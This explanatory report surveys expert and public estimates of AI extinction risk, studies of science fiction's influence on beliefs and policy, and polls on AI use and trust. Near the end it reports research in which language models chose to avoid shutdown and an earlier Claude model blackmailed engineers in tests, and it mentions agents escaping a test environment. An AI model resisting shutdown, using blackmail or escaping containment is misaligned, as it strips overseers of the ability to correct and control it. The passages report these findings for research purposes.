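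AI Impacts ran a fourth survey in 2024, but in late 2025 it was still promising the results. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* cites a December 2024 survey of researchers whose median estimate of the chance of extinction or extreme disempowerment was 10 percent. A quarter of them put it at 1 percent or less, and another quarter at 25 percent or more. The 10 percent median is not necessarily a rise from 2023, when AI Impacts found medians of both 5 and 10 percent, depending on how the question was worded.

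### Worries in researchers' own words

In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London asked AI researchers an open question: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analyses 4,260 responses to the survey, 3,718 of which included an answer to this question. The team sorted the answers by hand. Only 3.4 percent named existential risk, fewer than named malicious use (10.6 percent), misuse (9.9 percent), misinformation (8.8 percent) or jobs (7.1 percent). The paper concludes that researchers mostly see AI as a normal technology, in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense.

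The low figure depends partly on how the team drew its categories. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, says in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3 percent "doesn’t tell the full story", because more people worried about controlling advanced AI. The team counted alignment and control (4 percent), advanced AI (2 percent), unspecified fears about safety (1.6 percent) and human disempowerment (1 percent) separately. With existential risk, these total at most 12 percent, or less if some answers fell into several categories. Added up the same way, worries about how people use AI come to nearly 25 percent, which is still the larger group, but by about two to one instead of seven to one.

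Commercial worries were common too. Besides jobs, researchers named concentrated power (3.9 percent), development for profit (3.2 percent) and the conduct of technology companies (2.1 percent) as their greatest worry. Only 0.2 percent, about seven people, named competition or conflict between countries, though a few others mentioned armed forces when they wrote about malicious use.

The findings of the two surveys are compatible. AI Impacts found that the typical researcher sees a real chance of human extinction, and UCL found that almost no researcher is preoccupied with it. Suppose every researcher put the chance of extinction at 5 percent but was nearly certain that deepfakes would distort elections. AI Impacts would then report a median of 5 percent, and UCL would find that researchers named misinformation and not extinction. When AI Impacts asked its own respondents how much concern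 11 dangers deserved, the spread of false information did come first, with 86 percent calling for substantial or extreme concern.

This explanation doesn't fully explain why researchers would worry more about deepfakes than about a 5 percent chance that everyone will die, which amounts to more than 400 million deaths on average. Some may think extinction is too distant to worry about, or beyond their influence. Others may have had no number in mind until AI Impacts asked for one.

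Some evidence suggests that such numbers are unstable. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment by Ezra Karger and others in which college graduates estimated existential risks from AI. Those who first saw the odds of rare events, such as death by lightning, and then had to answer in the form "1 in X" gave estimates nearly a million times lower than the others did. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that a researcher who meant one in a million would type 0 or 1, not 5, and that researchers who have thought a lot about the subject give similar or slightly higher numbers. The second point is weakened by people's tendency to think most about the dangers they already fear.

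O'Donovan and colleagues also object that AI Impacts treats researchers as especially able to predict the future. AI Impacts agrees that researchers are unreliable forecasters. It makes the more limited claim that their answers disprove the old assumption that nobody in the field is worried about extinction. The UCL survey doesn't contradict this claim.

### Who answers and who refuses

Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, was one of the 20,000 researchers AI Impacts invited to take its 2023 survey, but he declined after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some required him to assume that people would eventually build a machine better than humans at every task, which not all researchers expect. He thought almost any answer to those questions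 could support an alarming headline, and he wanted researchers to assess each risk carefully instead of guessing.

Another researcher, Tim van Erven, regretted taking part because the questions did not say how extinction was supposed to happen. Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face ignored her invitation, as she does most requests for work from strangers, and suspected that junior researchers were more likely to accept. She also pointed out that AI Impacts had left out the main AI ethics conferences. Other critics noted that AI Impacts got some of its money from groups connected with effective altruism.

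Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replied that researchers' views on existential risk deserve at least one survey. AI Impacts has also answered the criticism that worried people were more likely to respond. Its invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. About 95 percent of those who answered any question reached the end, so few can have quit in protest at the questions about extinction. Respondents who had given little or no thought to machines smarter than people also gave a median estimate of 5 percent.

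The last point is the most persuasive, because people who have barely thought about a subject are unlikely to fill in a survey to promote their view of it. But Dietterich left before answering anything, so he does not count as a dropout. AI Impacts believes such refusals are rare.

In a comment on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a forum post about the survey's results, Paul Christiano estimated how much response bias could distort them. About 40 percent of respondents put at least a 10 percent chance on extinction or something similar. If worried researchers were three times as likely to respond as the rest, the true share would be about 20 percent, which is much lower but still substantial. The bias could also run in the other direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that such surveys may attract people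 who are optimistic about the field.

UCL's survey has the same weakness, since most of the people invited to either survey did not respond. AI Impacts puts its own response rate at 15 percent and UCL's at 4 percent, while O'Donovan and colleagues put UCL's at 7.6 percent. The UCL team counted everyone who started the survey, whereas AI Impacts counted only the responses that the UCL team analysed. The 7.6 percent figure is the fairer comparison, because AI Impacts' 15 percent includes anyone who answered at least one question. Unlike UCL, AI Impacts also paid its respondents.

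### The forecasts of 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute keeps a panel of AI experts, superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and members of the public. Between May 19 and June 10, 2026, it asked them how likely AI was to cause an event by 2050 that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The median expert said 62 percent and the median superforecaster 70 percent, according to the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). The public's figure was 35 percent.

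These high figures are mostly about accidents and attacks. A collision between two crowded trains caused by faulty AI signalling would count. The forecasters most often expected cyberattacks or errors in critical infrastructure, followed by military systems. The institute asked separately about a catastrophe that would kill more than a tenth of humanity, and those answers are easier to compare with other estimates of extreme risk.

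| Who answered | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|
| AI authors, surveyed by Grace and colleagues in 2023 | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment, at any time | 5% |
| Experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, 2026 | An AI-related catastrophe kills over 10% of humanity by 2100 | 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |
| 59 leaders in the AI safety field, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100, from any cause | 25% |
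| Audience at a Harvard event on AI risk, before it began | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 40–60% |

The differences between these groups have much to do with how people came to be in them. The Harvard audience answered a question adapted from AI Impacts' survey. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes the gap in answers partly to self-selection, since people who attend an event about extinction tend to be worried about it already. The wording also differed slightly, and AI had improved in the two years between the surveys.

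The 59 safety leaders had accepted invitations to a meeting about existential risk and agreed to make their answers public. Most had chosen their careers because they believed the risk was high, so a low median would have been surprising. Their lowest answer was 5 percent, the same as the median among AI authors in 2023.

Asked where the field should put more effort, 43 of the 59 respondents chose the danger of people using AI to seize power. On average, respondents wanted slightly less effort on takeover by the AI itself, mainly because of those who expected AGI to arrive later. Some attention in the group most associated with fears of rogue AI had therefore moved to the people who control AI, though some respondents had read memos recommending this before they answered.

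The forecasting panel is broader, but the institute still had to decide who counted as an expert. The panel's estimates depend heavily on the speed of progress. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant in 2030, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical work. Two people could accept both of the panel's figures and still disagree about how worried to be, if one thinks the rapid scenario is likely and the other thinks it is a fantasy.

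Experts remained divided after the summer's incidents. In November 2026 the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* asked 50 Nordic researchers and other experts how likely AI was to cause extinction or a comparable loss of control by 2050. Three mathematics professors in Gothenburg put the chance at 60 to 80 percent, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*. Others called the evidence very weak, and a third group thought nobody knew enough to give a number.

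### Hinton, Bengio and LeCun

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are the best-known AI experts to have changed their minds. They and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on the neural networks behind modern AI.

Before 2023, Hinton's worries about AI were about how governments would use it. In the 1980s he left the United States for Canada, partly because he did not want Pentagon money for his research. In 2015 he told Nick Bostrom, in a conversation reported by *The New Yorker*, that he expected political systems to use AI to terrorise people. He did not expect human-level AI before 2070.

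In spring 2023 Geoffrey Hinton said he had been wrong about when AI would surpass people, and now expected it to happen in 5 to 20 years. He had long assumed that computers would improve by becoming more like brains, but had begun to think that digital networks might already have a better way of learning. A thousand copies of a model can each learn from different data and then share the results by combining their numerical weights, while a thousand people would have to explain what they had learned to one another. Chatbots also seemed to hold far more knowledge than any person, with far fewer connections than a human brain.

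According to IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026), he told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10 percent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade did not seem unreasonable. He added that nobody knows how to estimate that chance.

Bengio had known the arguments about loss of control for years, but thought there was plenty of time. He changed his mind in the months after ChatGPT's release and signed the open letter of March 2023. He later said that he had thought AI that could escape human control was decades or centuries away, and now thought it might take only a few years. He also wrote that researchers find such a conclusion hard to accept because it casts doubt on the value of their life's work.

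Both men changed their minds after using the new products, not because of a film, and both concluded that the danger was closer than they had thought. If experience with real AI dispelled the fear, one would expect the opposite. Hinton worried first about armies and governments and later about the machines themselves, which reverses the order in the common account. But these are only two cases, and journalists reported them because they were surprising.

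LeCun saw the same systems but argues that language models understand too little of the physical world to lead to superhuman AI, and that engineers will build goals and limits into whatever replaces them. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) puts his estimate of the risk below 0.01 percent, compared with 20 percent for Bengio and 10 to 20 percent for Hinton. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) sums up his position as "We Just Won't Build Unfriendly AI". That position assumes that competition between companies will leave engineers time to build the limits properly.

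Many researchers shared his doubts about the technology. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* reports that in an AAAI survey published in March 2025, 76 percent of 475 researchers thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce general intelligence. Others doubt particular steps in the disaster scenarios. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Eric Xing, a machine-learning professor who also has a doctorate in microbiology, said that assembling a new virus was like building with Lego without instructions and would probably fail. His objection is a good one, but it applies only to scenarios in which AI makes a virus.

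### Why experts disagree

Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with training or experience in AI for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and found that their beliefs tended to fall into two clusters. Some respondents saw AI as a tool that people could always switch off, while others saw it as a possible agent that would develop drives to protect itself and gain control. Overall, 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43 percent thought people generally overstated those risks.

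Field also asked the experts whether they knew certain ideas from safety research. Sixty-three percent had never heard of what Bostrom calls instrumental convergence, or knew only the name. Among those who knew the term "scalable oversight", which refers to ways of supervising AI more capable than its supervisors, 15 percent agreed that people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41 percent of the others.

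Field suggests that much scepticism about AI risk comes from not knowing the safety research. But people who are already worried have more reason to read it, so the worry may have come first. The link was also weak, since familiarity with instrumental convergence accounted for only about 5 percent of the variation in whether people thought the risks were overstated.

In a small experiment within the survey, each participant read one of four texts, among them a passage by Stuart Russell on alignment, part of Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* and a *Wired* article that did not mention extinction. Opinions hardly changed, whichever text people read. A few pages may be too little to change an expert's mind, and only 87 people got that far in the survey. Still, if ignorance of the arguments were the main obstacle, a clear explanation would probably have had more effect.

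Only a tenth of the people Field emailed replied, and most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a fellowship Field took part in. The survey is therefore better evidence of how experts' beliefs are related than of how many experts hold them.

### Experts and the public

Most comparisons find experts more hopeful about AI than other people. In 2024 Pew Research Center asked 1,013 American AI experts and more than 5,000 other adults many of the same questions, and it published the results in April 2025. Fifty-six percent of the experts, but only 17 percent of the public, expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. Most of the public expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, compared with 39 percent of the experts. More than half of both groups worried that the government would do too little to regulate AI.

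UCL's researchers were even more hopeful. Only 9 percent thought the risks of AI outweighed its benefits, compared with 28 percent of people in a British government survey. But when they chose from a list of harms, both groups put disinformation, use of data without consent and cybercrime at the top.

Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Misalignments in AI Perception*, found one reason for the difference. They asked 119 academic experts and 1,110 members of the public to rate 71 possible developments, from AI that creates many jobs to AI that considers humans a threat. The experts saw less risk and more benefit than the public did. In their overall judgement, the experts also gave risk about a third as much weight as benefit, while the public gave it half as much weight as benefit. An expert and a member of the public could therefore agree on how dangerous a system was and still disagree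 about whether to welcome it.

This can be consistent with the Forecasting Research Institute's result, even though its experts thought a deadly or very costly AI event much more likely than the public did. Experts expect AI to be used almost everywhere, which makes both large benefits and at least one large accident more likely. Similarly, an engineer can be sure that an airliner will crash somewhere in the next 25 years and still think aviation does more good than harm. In a survey by Luye Bao and others that O'Donovan and colleagues describe, 41 percent of AI scientists expected both high risks and high benefits, about twice the share among the public.

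Researchers also tend to think the public worries for the wrong reasons. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 55 percent said that people's concerns about future risks from AI were largely or almost entirely due to misunderstandings of the research. Many of those respondents must still have put the chance of extinction at 5 percent or more.

### Changed minds or different people

Individual researchers may have changed their minds even though the median stayed stable. For each survey, AI Impacts contacts researchers who have published recently, and the field has grown very quickly. Half the respondents in 2023 had worked in their area of AI for five years or less, so many were probably not publishing in it at the time of the first survey in 2016. Some established researchers may have become more worried while calmer newcomers joined, or the reverse, without affecting the median.

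The group of people called experts has also changed. In 2009 AAAI could report the scepticism of a panel of well-known researchers as the view of the profession. By 2025 safety research was an occupation, and Field's survey included safety researchers among the experts. Asked whether catastrophic risks are overstated, they averaged 1.6 on a five-point scale, where 5 meant strong agreement, while engineers and researchers in industry averaged 3.6. A journalist who interviews more safety researchers than before will hear more alarm from "AI experts", even if nobody has changed their mind.

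There are signs of a wider change since then. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 35 percent of respondents said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 38 percent said faster progress would. The questions differed, though, and not everyone who wants a slowdown fears extinction. Only repeated surveys of the same people can distinguish researchers changing their minds from changes in who works in the field. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel is designed to do this, but it began in 2025, two years after Hinton and Bengio changed their minds.

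## Does science fiction shape what people believe about AI?

Surveys show what researchers and the public fear about AI, but rarely why they fear it. People commonly trace these fears to fiction about rogue machines. That explanation can be right only if the stories were about something other than companies and weapons, and if they changed what people believed.

### What the stories contain

Some of the oldest artificial beings in Western literature are servants and guards. The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018) begins with the golden maidens who attend the god Hephaestus in the *Iliad*. In another Greek legend, Hephaestus made Talos, a bronze giant who patrolled the shores of Crete and threw stones at invaders. The Royal Society calls Talos "the first killer robot". In Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), a scientist's creature turns on him, and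 later writers told the same story about machines.

Isaac Asimov called the fear that robots would revolt against people the "Frankenstein complex". He was tired of that plot, so in the 1940s he began to write about robots that had to obey three laws, the first of which forbade them to harm people or stand by while people came to harm. In his stories the complex is largely a commercial problem, because frightened people do not want to buy robots. In "Little Lost Robot" (1947), robots at a government research base keep dragging scientists away from mild radiation, so the base has the manufacturer weaken the first law in a few robots. An irritated scientist tells one of these to get lost. It hides among identical-looking robots that have the full law, and attacks the company's psychologist when she finds it.

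Most of the famous machines that followed also belong to a government, an army or a company.

| Work | Who has the machine built | What for | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| *R.U.R.* (1920) | A company | Cheap labour, then soldiers | The robots kill almost everyone |
| *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) | The American space programme | Running a spaceship | HAL kills most of the crew, who had planned to disconnect it |
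| *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970) | The US government | Controlling nuclear missiles | It joins its Soviet counterpart and rules humanity to prevent war |
| *WarGames* (1983) | The US military | Planning and launching a nuclear war | It cannot tell a game from a real war |
| *The Terminator* (1984) | The US military | Running the country's defences | It starts a nuclear war |
| *The Matrix* (1999) | Barely explained | Barely explained | Machines keep people in capsules as a source of power |
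| *Her* (2013) | A software company | Assistance and company, for sale | It outgrows its users and leaves them |
| *Ex Machina* (2014) | The head of a search company | A prototype | It helps to kill him and escapes |

Several of these works explain what the machines' owners wanted, so a viewer could come away afraid of the machine or of the people who ordered it. In *R.U.R.*, the robot company's business manager, besieged by robots, says the company made so many because the whole world wanted them. At the start of *WarGames*, the Air Force puts a computer in charge of its missiles because too many officers refused to launch during a drill. The inventor in *Ex Machina* built his robot's mind from what people typed into his search engine.

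These eight works are famous examples, not a representative sample. Valdivia Alonso (2026), in *Imagining AI futures in mainstream cinema*, found that films with rebellious machines are usually very violent and show the most powerful sort of AI, an independent general intelligence.

Stephen Cave, co-author of the 2018 paper on race rhetoric, and Kanta Dihal studied a much larger collection. In *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019) they sorted the ideas in 300 works, some of them non-fiction, into four hopes, each with a matching fear:

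- **Immortality and inhumanity:** AI could help people live far longer, but they might lose their identity on the way.
- **Ease and obsolescence:** machines could free people from work, but also put them out of work.
- **Gratification and alienation:** AI could satisfy every desire, until people no longer needed one another.
- **Dominance and uprising:** AI could give people military power over others, and then turn that power on them.

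Whether people feel hope or fear about AI depends on whether they control it. A robot that does accounts frees up time for a shopkeeper who buys it, but it takes the job of a bookkeeper whose employer buys it. In this scheme, fear of unemployment is as much a part of AI stories as fear of revolt, and the revolt threatens people who wanted better weapons. Fiction therefore already contained the commercial and military worries that are supposed to have replaced science-fiction fears.

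### From a plot to a belief

Stories could still have made one of these fears seem likelier than the others. Tversky and Kahneman's work on ease of recall suggests one way, since more people can picture a robot army than a biased scoring program. Fiction may also provide a plot into which people fit later events. When OpenAI's agents got out of their test environment in 2026, anyone who had seen *The Terminator* already knew a story about a machine that escapes its makers, while few people knew one about a badly isolated test.

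For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) studied how people use science-fiction plots by interviewing 60 students in Budapest, none of them in science or engineering. They asked the students to imagine a bad future with AI and a good one, however unlikely, and asked separately what they really expected. The students imagined bad futures easily. About a third used a film as shorthand, including one who answered, "Like the Matrix!" Their descriptions of good futures were mostly short and vague, such as better healthcare or robots that washed the dishes.

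Fifty of the 60 students brought up science fiction without prompting, but only two thought that films about AI were highly realistic. Six called them entirely unrealistic, and most of the others saw some truth in them but thought the films greatly exaggerated it. Many put the worst scenarios 100 to 200 years away. A few had become more favourable to AI because they thought films portrayed it so unfairly. These were young, educated people in one city, but their answers show that people can know a science-fiction plot well without expecting it to happen.

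Editors' choice of pictures may be a third route. Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute told Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI* that when the institute began to talk about AI risk, every article about its work had a Terminator in it. Editors need something to show, and a language model has no face. Film-makers have the same difficulty, and actors can play AIs with human bodies, which is one reason the Royal Society found so many of them.

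### What British adults had heard

In *Scary Robots* (2019), Cave, Coughlan and Dihal reported a survey of 1,078 people in Britain. They first asked respondents how they would describe AI to a friend. Of the 622 who answered, a quarter mentioned robots, but only 14 mentioned fiction. Six of those named Steven Spielberg's film *A.I. Artificial Intelligence* and two named *The Terminator*.

The survey then presented the four hopes and four fears. It described an uprising mildly, as AI that "might enable computers to become more powerful than us". Forty-four percent had heard this idea and 45 percent were concerned about it. More people had heard of obsolescence (55 percent) and more were concerned about it (51 percent), though the question combined job loss with machines replacing friends. The survey classed AI that strengthens the military with smarter weapons as a hope, but twice as many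 people were concerned about it as excited. The survey took place about four years before ChatGPT, when, according to the common account, people thought mainly of rogue machines.

Cave and colleagues note that British tabloids often put pictures of the Terminator beside harmless news about AI. So they were surprised that people with less education and lower incomes were less likely to have heard of an AI uprising (39 percent) than better-off people (47 percent). If the pictures led people to expect an uprising, tabloid readers should have been the most familiar with the idea. Men knew it better than women, perhaps because publishers and studios long aimed science fiction at boys.

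### Does watching science fiction cause fear?

Comparing viewers with non-viewers cannot show whether science fiction shapes beliefs about AI, because people choose what they watch. Someone who sees every robot film may have learned to fear robots from them, or may have watched them because robots already fascinated him, as is often true of fans. In *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) surveyed Americans more than once and found that watching science fiction was associated with changes in support for AI only under some conditions. The timing of press coverage also gives the theory little support. Fast and Horvitz found that coverage linked AI most strongly with science fiction about two decades before reporters wrote most about losing control of it.

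The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested whether science fiction shapes opinions of autonomous weapons in an experiment published in 2018 and described in their article for Good Authority. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans what they thought of such weapons and which popular films and series they had seen from a list that included several with killer robots. Half the sample was asked about the films and series first. If memories of *The Terminator* made people oppose autonomous weapons, those reminded of it just before giving an opinion should have opposed them more.

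Across the whole sample, the reminder made no significant difference, and neither did calling the weapons "killer robots". People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed than others, and the reminder strengthened their opposition. When Young and Carpenter asked people to explain their views, few mentioned fiction, and most gave moral or practical objections to letting a machine decide whom to kill. Young and Carpenter concluded that Americans dislike these weapons mainly because of objections to the weapons themselves, rather than because of science fiction.

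That is good evidence against the charge that campaigners frighten the public by referring to a film. The result for keen fans is weaker, since researchers who look at small groups within a sample are more likely to find a difference by chance. The experiment also tested the effect of a reminder of the films, not the effect of the films themselves. By 2018 *The Terminator* had been out for 34 years, and even Americans who had never seen it knew what happened. One of the Hungarian students said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it."

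Paul Scharre, the former Pentagon official who criticised *Slaughterbots*, asks whether people would fear autonomous weapons at all if James Cameron had never made the *Terminator* films (quoted by the Estonian think tank ICDS, 2018). Testing this would require a comparison group that had grown up without the films. Other countries might provide a rough equivalent, since audiences in Japan, for example, know many friendly robots. But countries also differ in many other ways, and Bode et al. (2024) write in *Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence* that researchers know relatively little about how such stories affect the public anywhere.

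Experiments that show people something new do find effects on their attitudes, which often become more favourable. In *How multimodal narrative and visual representations of human-like service robots shape attitudes* (2025), participants watched videos and read short scenes about service robots. Afterwards, their negative attitudes had fallen by about 0.4 standard deviations, a medium-sized change, and they felt much closer to the robots. In an earlier field experiment by Martina Mara and Markus Appel, visitors who read a short story about an android before meeting it found it less eerie. Neither experiment shows that the change lasts for years.

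A newer experiment may explain why stories change opinions on some subjects and not others. In *The As-If Machine* (2026), people worked with an AI program to imagine how a distant policy risk might affect them personally. This made the risks feel closer, but it changed opinions about policy less reliably. Opinions changed more on satellites than on science funding. Science funding had received about 30 times as much news coverage, so people may already have made up their minds about it. If the same is true of AI, fiction had its best chance to shape opinion before chatbots arrived, when most people had thought little about the subject. That would support part of the common account, though the experiment did not involve films or the dangers of AI.

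Fiction can also affect attitudes other than the ones researchers expect. Jones and Paris, in *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018), expected that stories such as *The Hunger Games* might make people trust government less. Across three experiments, they found that trust did not fall, but people became more willing to justify radical and even violent political action. A film about a machine takeover might likewise change what viewers consider justified to prevent one, without changing their estimate of the danger. Pintér (2026) reviewed the research on science fiction about AI and robots and concluded that its influence on the public depends heavily on context.

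### Presidents and generals

A story that hardly moves the average voter may still matter if it reaches someone in power. On June 4, 1983, Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames*, in which a teenager breaks into a military computer by telephone and nearly sets off a nuclear war. According to *Dark Territory*, the journalist Fred Kaplan's history of cyberwar, Reagan described the plot to a White House meeting a few days later and asked General John Vessey, the country's most senior officer, whether it could really happen. Vessey looked into it and reported that the problem was much worse than the president thought. In September 1984 Reagan signed NSDD-145, a directive on the security of government computers.

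*WarGames* is about the best-documented case of a film influencing policy on computers. It had this influence partly because its writers were well informed. They had consulted Willis Ware, an engineer at the RAND Corporation who had been warning about computer break-ins since 1967. But the film probably only brought the decision forward, because in the summer of 1983 investigators caught a group of young people from Milwaukee who had broken into computers at Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory. Reagan's directive dealt with the realistic half of the film's plot, covering intruders and eavesdroppers but not computers that start wars.

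Forty years later, at Camp David, Joe Biden watched a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI, some months before he signed an order on AI safety. Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that if Biden had not been worried before, the film gave him plenty more to worry about. Biden's staff had already been working on AI policy for some time, so the film can have had only a small part in the order.

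More often, officials use fiction to explain what they already think. Reynolds (2023), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, collected examples from American defence. In 2016 General Paul Selva used the phrase "Terminator conundrum" for the problem of knowing what is in the mind of a machine that can kill. Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, asked what the United States should do if its competitors "go to Terminators" that decide faster than people, even if they decide badly. Work was using a film about losing control of a weapon to raise the concern that the United States might lack such weapons.

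Reynolds thinks such talk distracts from what armies already do with AI, such as sorting intelligence and suggesting targets, and encourages the belief that whoever has the best technology will win easily. His examples show how officials talk, but not that films changed their plans. A general who wants Congress to understand him will mention a film that everyone there has seen. It is more worrying when officials mistake fiction for engineering. Dihal notes in the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL* that a 100-page US Navy report referred to Asimov's laws, which he invented as a storytelling device.

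### Does fiction distort the law or prepare people?

Some lawyers think fiction leads legislators to regulate the wrong thing. Neil Richards, a law professor, and William Smart, a roboticist, warned in 2013 against the "android fallacy", the habit of treating a robot as a kind of person because it looks or acts like one. If a care robot drops a patient, for example, a judge who thinks of the robot as a nurse will ask what it meant to do, rather than who designed its grip and who decided to sell it.

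In February 2017, the European Parliament passed a resolution on robotics that opened with Frankenstein's monster, the golem of Prague and Čapek's robots. The Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most advanced robots "electronic persons", responsible for damage they caused. More than 150 experts in law, robotics and other fields objected in an open letter, writing that the idea overrated what robots could do and rested on a picture of them distorted by science fiction. They also feared that manufacturers would escape responsibility. The Commission did not adopt the proposal.

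The usual reply is that people cannot prepare for something they have never imagined. Javorsky makes this argument, and her institute runs competitions for stories and scripts in which AI turns out well. Reynolds accepts that fiction can help analysts break habits of thought, and the US military has tried using it this way. *WarGames* is better evidence for the argument than any competition so far, because it prompted a president to ask his generals a question that experts had been raising for 16 years.

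The film helped because the break-in it showed was technically plausible, which Vessey could confirm by asking. The Parliament had less to check its picture against, because no robot in 2017 was close to being a person. A fear or proposal that began with a film needs evidence from elsewhere. But Vicsek and Pinter suggest that people may also dismiss a real problem with AI because it sounds like the plot of a film.

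### When AI models learn from the stories

Language models learn from text that includes novels, film summaries and essays about AI risk. *Alignment Pretraining*, by Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), compared small models whose training text differed only in its material about AI. The researchers gave the models thousands of choices between a safe action and a harmful one, such as avoiding a shutdown. A model trained on ordinary web text chose the harmful action 45 percent of the time. The figure was 31 percent when the researchers removed most writing about AI, 51 percent when they added invented documents about badly behaved AI and 9 percent when they added documents about well-behaved AI. The documents about badly behaved AI had no effect on questions about situations they did not cover, and the model trained on them behaved better than the ordinary one after further training. The added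 documents mixed fiction with news and research papers, so the experiment cannot show how much of the effect came from fiction. *Teaching Claude Why*, by Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), investigated why an earlier model had blackmailed engineers in tests. The researchers thought it had fallen back on expectations about AI that it had "most likely" learned from science fiction, and they cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 percent using documents about the company's principles and stories about admirable AIs. Silicon Canals (2026) first reported that science fiction was the proven cause, then corrected its article because this was only the researchers' preferred explanation.

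Critics had complained that science fiction gives people the wrong idea of how machines behave. If these researchers are right, it may also affect how the machines behave, and so may the AI safety field's own warnings, which Tice and colleagues used as a source for their test questions. But adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones, so developers can try to correct the effect even if novelists keep writing about hostile machines.

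## Does everyday use of AI calm the fear of losing control?

Isaac Asimov's first readers had no real robots to compare with the ones in his stories. About half of American adults now use chatbots and can compare fictional AI such as HAL with a program that drafts their letters. Using AI more should reduce fear that comes from unfamiliarity, but fear of what AI can do should grow as companies build more capable systems.

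Older research on risk gives some support to both predictions. In the 1980s the psychologist Paul Slovic found that people rated a danger largely by how new and poorly understood it seemed and how much they dreaded it. Dread mattered more, and it was linked to a sense that nobody could control the danger and that it might kill many people at once. Using a chatbot can make AI seem less strange without making a superintelligence seem any easier to control.

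AI use and capability have both grown since 2022, and greater capability could raise fear as much as everyday use calms it. Most polls that record how much people use AI measure opinions about its general effect on society, which reflect the fear of losing control only indirectly.

### More users and less enthusiasm

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew survey of 5,119 American adults from February 2026, which found that 49 percent used chatbots, up from 33 percent in 2024. Pew had changed the question slightly since 2024, but other pollsters also found rapid growth. In the 2026 Pew survey, only 16 percent expected AI to have a positive effect on society over the next 20 years, while 40 percent expected a negative one.

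Adults under 30 were the age group most likely to use chatbots (66 percent) and the most pessimistic about AI. According to Pew Research Center's *Young adults are more skeptical about AI’s future impact* (2026), 48 percent of them expected it to have a negative effect on society, compared with 35 percent of people aged 65 and over, only 23 percent of whom used chatbots. But Americans with high incomes used chatbots at the same rate as the under-30s, and only 33 percent of them expected a negative effect. Asian Americans had the highest rate of use (70 percent), and more of them expected a positive effect than a negative one. A group's expectations may depend less on how much it uses AI than on what it stands to gain or lose.

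Pew also asked people what technology first came to mind when they thought of AI. About three in ten named chatbots, and about one in ten named robots or science fiction, including *The Terminator*. Even if everyone in that tenth was a pessimist, about three-quarters of the pessimists must have thought of something else first. Pew had never asked this before, so nobody knows how many people would have named a film in 2015.

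Bentley University and Gallup have asked Americans since 2023 whether AI does more harm than good. The share who thought so fell from 40 percent in 2023 to 31 percent in 2025, as one would expect if people were getting used to AI. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share then rose to 39 percent in 2026, although more people than before called themselves knowledgeable about AI. Among adults aged 18 to 29, the share began rising a year earlier and rose further, from a low of 27 percent in 2024 to 36 percent in 2025 and 47 percent in 2026.

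People had also noticed that AI was improving. Between 2023 and 2026, the share who thought AI was worse than a person at driving fell by seven points, and the share who thought it was worse at giving financial advice fell by six. Most of those who changed their answer now rated AI about equal to people. This fits the prediction that fear grows as AI becomes more capable, though Gallup does not report whether the same respondents had become more worried.

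*Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) reports a similar cooling in Switzerland. In surveys of about 1,500 adults in early 2022 and about 1,500 in the summer of 2023, people accepted AI less readily after ChatGPT's arrival than before it.

Trust in AI has not grown with use either. The Quinnipiac University Poll found that the share of Americans who used AI to research topics that interested them rose from 37 percent in April 2025 to 51 percent in March 2026. The share who thought they could trust its information most or almost all of the time hardly changed, at 21 percent. Over the same period, the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44 to 55 percent.

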